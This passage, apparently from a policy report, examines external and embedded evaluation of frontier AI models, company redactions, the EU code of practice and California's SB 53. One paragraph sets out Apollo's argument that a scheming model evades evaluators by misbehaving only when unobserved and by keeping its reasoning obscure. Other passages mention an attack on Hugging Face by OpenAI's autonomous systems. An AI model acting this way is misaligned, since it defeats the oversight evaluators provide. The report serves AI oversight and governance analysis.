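The oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This may be the most useful of the four, because evaluators that depend on repeat business can currently lose clients for being harsh but rarely lose anything for being lenient.

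### What companies removed in 2025

A company can also shape a report through its right to keep information confidential. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was redacted from METR's public report on GPT-5: details of the "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

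Companies kept this control in early 2026, when METR examined several of them at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public version only after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

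### Evaluators inside the companies

By the autumn of 2026, evaluators were arguing that testing a finished model comes too late, however long the testing lasts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo wrote that the problem had arisen much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing the final checkpoint. Companies use models internally long before they release them, and the danger depends partly on how well they monitor that use.

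Apollo had made a more technical argument in July. It said that to escape detection, a scheming model must misbehave only when it can get away with it, and its reasoning must be too obscure for an evaluator to follow. If a model acquires these traits gradually during training, which Apollo thought possible, an early checkpoint could show signs of scheming that have disappeared from the final one. Apollo was "very uncertain" about this but thought it likely. It proposed that companies give outsiders access first to intermediate checkpoints, then to training data, and then to a record of what the companies had changed when training went wrong.

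This work can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release, which removes one of the main objections to long testing windows. Apollo was also arguing for a service it intended to provide. Still, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, a research non-profit, reached a similar conclusion. It recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate disputes.

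An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a company's models and information, close to that of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, soon did the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give this access to a METR team. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with desks and equipment at Anthropic, and that the company can't veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

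In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

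That is a plausible reason, and a company trying to bury the report would probably not have let the main finding through. But although Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusion, it could stop METR from publishing the evidence behind it, so readers can't check the finding for themselves.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four evaluators and gave each a separate task. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs of scheming. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor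 and debug its training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. None of Apollo's four rules would cover the conflict of interest that arises when the tested company might buy its evaluator.

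OpenAI can ask all four evaluators to redact confidential information or delay publication. None of the detailed terms below lets a company block a whole report, but some of OpenAI's terms come close to giving it a veto over particular subjects.

| Agreement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still tell readers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | METR |
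| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions | Mowshowitz, quoting Apollo |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions | Transluce |

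Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the argument for embedding evaluators was largely about the risks of models the public can't use. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment,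 though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators in OpenAI's programme seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

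Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can decide how much of it to continue. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

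## What did the EU code and California's law require?

In 2025, evaluators still needed an invitation from the company whose model they wanted to test. That year, the EU and California both wrote external evaluation into their rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to having external evaluators test their most advanced models, while California's law only requires companies to describe how they use such evaluators.

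### A voluntary code for binding duties

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not specify whether outsiders do any of the testing.

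The code, published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act, and says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them. For signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

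Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on external evaluation. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

The experts who led the drafting of that chapter spent nine months on it and wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs". In their statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that within a few years, hundreds of models could meet the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

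### What signatories owe an evaluator

The main rule is in Appendix 3.5 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Before releasing a model, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, in addition to running their own tests. The rule applies to each systemic risk separately, so hiring a hacking specialist covers only cyber-attacks. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

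A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and the two models must have no known differences that may materially increase the risk. The company can disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. It decides for itself whether the model qualifies, but must justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

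This exception makes sense for minor updates, but the rules for choosing a reference model are lenient. Any model that was on the market before the code was published can qualify, even if no one outside the company has ever tested it, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception covers a company that looks for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. It must start searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can still release the model. The code has no rule about what the company must offer candidates, so a low fee or unattractive contract terms could help it qualify for the exception.

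Appendix 3.4 sets rules on time and access for "model evaluation teams", including the company's own, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outsiders. Teams must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". This is a benchmark, so a company can argue that a particular test needs less time. The appendix also does not require evaluators to spend those days on the final version of the model.

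The rule on access is even looser. Teams must have "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", to the model's chain of thought, a version with the fewest safeguards, and its activations and gradients (measurements from inside the model). Two companies could both claim to comply even if one allowed only ordinary queries and the other gave access to the model's internals.

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to make such claims easier to compare:

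- At the first level, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information about the model.
- At the second, they have "grey-box" access, which exposes some of the model's workings, and substantial information.
- At the third, they have white-box access and comprehensive information.

Evaluators would need roughly the third level of access to use activations and gradients. A company could share the chain of thought or a helpful-only version of the model without granting that much access. The levels give companies and evaluators common terms for describing access, but someone still has to decide which level is adequate for a given risk.

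Under Appendix 3.5, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' test runs without express permission. The British institute seeks a similar guarantee in its own agreements.

### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 of the chapter gives evaluators stronger rights once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

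Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

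Appendix 3.5 does not give this protection to evaluators who test before release. The company must include any available reports from these evaluators in its own report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It must also tell the office what access and resources the evaluators had, and whether their findings influenced the decision to release. The AI Office can therefore learn that an evaluator had too little time even if the public does not.

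### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

The chapter defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory". The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control, and suitable contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom.

The definition excludes evaluators that depend on a developer, but a firm can take a developer's money without depending on it. A firm that earns 2% of its income from OpenAI could lose the contract and carry on, while one that earns half its income there would probably have to dismiss staff and seems unlikely to meet the definition. The code sets no threshold for how much income counts as dependence.

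The small market makes this a practical problem. If the drafters were right that only 5 to 15 companies have these duties, an evaluator funded entirely by their fees would get at least a fifteenth of its income from its largest client, and a third if it had three equal clients. The commercial products that Apollo and Irregular sell could reduce their dependence on these clients, as long as the buyers aren't the same few AI companies.

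METR takes no fees, but it depends on companies for access, which could count as "operational" dependence. Every evaluator needs access, though, so a reading that strict would disqualify all of them. Government institutes have the clearest claim to independence, but the code doesn't require companies to use them.

The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on these questions and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

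### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office collected information from companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the Commission's FAQ.

These dialogues remain its preferred first step, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. If they fail, the office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

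Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked, among other things, what access companies offered outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The second question is useful because a company can give an evaluator plenty of time and then ignore the results.

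Since then, hacking incidents involving the companies' own models have drawn much of the public attention. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. The Commission has not announced action against any company for neglecting external evaluation.

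The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to help. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out the procedure. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft version let the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Under the draft, the Commission could also make the company switch off logging that might record the tests. This is far more than the code guarantees to an evaluator hired by the company, and the company doesn't choose the tester.

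### California's duty to disclose

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

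AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, contains two duties that concern outside evaluators. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report.

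Neither provision requires a company to have outsiders evaluate its model. A developer could report that no outsiders were involved and still comply, unless it had promised in its framework to involve them. The law also doesn't define a third-party evaluator or include a test of independence.

A large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it promises outside testing of every major model and then skips one, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Because the law makes these voluntary promises enforceable, it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

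### How the audits disappeared

California's lawmakers had twice tried to require more. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor to check their compliance with it. Such an audit examines whether a company follows its safety rules, while an evaluation tests what a model can do. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards even to their basic uses. He then commissioned an expert group, whose June 2025 report favoured independent assessment.

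SB 53 had no audit clause in early July 2025, but its disclosure rules were much stricter than those that became law. An analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists what a developer would have had to publish about a third party it hired to assess a model:

- how much access the evaluator had before release, and for how long;
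- whether the evaluator was independent;
- any limits the developer placed on the assessment, or on what the evaluator could tell the public or government officials.

In 2025, outsiders had to piece these facts together from system cards and footnotes. The bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop firms that assess catastrophic risks for them from reporting certain concerns to the attorney general.

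At the hearing, the committee amended the bill to require yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. It approved the bill 9–0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have started in 2030 because the committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors. Developers would have kept the full audit report and sent the attorney general a summary.

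By September, the bill no longer included the audits. A second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes their removal and other cuts to "opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The disclosure about outside evaluators now had to cover only the extent of their involvement.

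It isn't clear who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, declined to say. It also reports that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group. Anthropic publicly supported the bill, while TechNet opposed it unless it was amended.

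Losing the July disclosures hurt external evaluation more than losing the audits. The disclosures would have begun when the law took effect and placed little burden on developers. The audits wouldn't have begun until 2030 and would have tested companies' paperwork more than their models.

SB 53 was still in force in September 2026, when Newsom signed a related bill, SB 813. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists SB 53 as existing law. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to set rules for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state register of AI auditors.

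SB 813 is clearer than the EU code on payment. A verification organisation may take "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but its pay can't depend on the result. The rest of SB 813's independence test is almost the same as the EU's, but it excludes only "operational or management dependence". California's lawmakers left out "financial", perhaps because they feared it would rule out ordinary fees.

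### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company has signed the EU code and is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. It finishes a model that outperforms every other model on the market, pays a specialist firm to test its hacking abilities for five business days, and releases it in Europe and California.

| | EU code | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's changes |
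|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider test the model? | Yes, for each systemic risk, unless an exception applies | No | No, but an auditor would check the company's protocol yearly from 2030 |
| Are five days enough? | Probably not | No minimum | No minimum |
| Who must learn about the five days? | The AI Office | Nobody | The public |

The model is more capable than any possible reference model, so the company would struggle to argue that it is "similarly safe". Five days is a quarter of the code's benchmark. The company might defend that if the evaluator had already built its tests on an earlier checkpoint and only needed to rerun them, but could not easily do so for a new kind of test or an uplift study. Even a perfect hacking test would leave the other three listed risks without an outside evaluator, unless the company had looked for evaluators and found none.

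The fee is unlikely to be a problem in itself, but the AI Office might ask how much of the evaluator's income comes from the company. If the office found the evaluation inadequate, it would probably start with a dialogue. The code is voluntary, so any fine would have to be for breaking the Act, and the company could argue that its internal tests were enough to comply with the Act.

In California, the company could write in its system card that an outside firm had tested the model's cyber abilities before release. It wouldn't have to mention the five days, the fee or any limits on what the firm could publish. The attorney general could act if the company's framework had promised more, or if the statement was materially misleading and not made reasonably and in good faith.

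### Standards without a regulator

Evaluators and companies have also written their own standards. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It has no legal force, but it can help evaluators negotiate. An evaluator offered five days of testing and a strict confidentiality clause can point to terms that other evaluators also expect.

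The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report on third-party assessment in August 2025. It says that outside assessment complements a company's internal testing and doesn't replace it. The EU code takes the same approach in Appendix 3.5, which adds outside tests to internal ones. But a signatory that wants to rely on internal tests alone has to qualify for one of the code's two exceptions and explain its decision to the AI Office, whereas a purely voluntary standard would leave the choice to the company.
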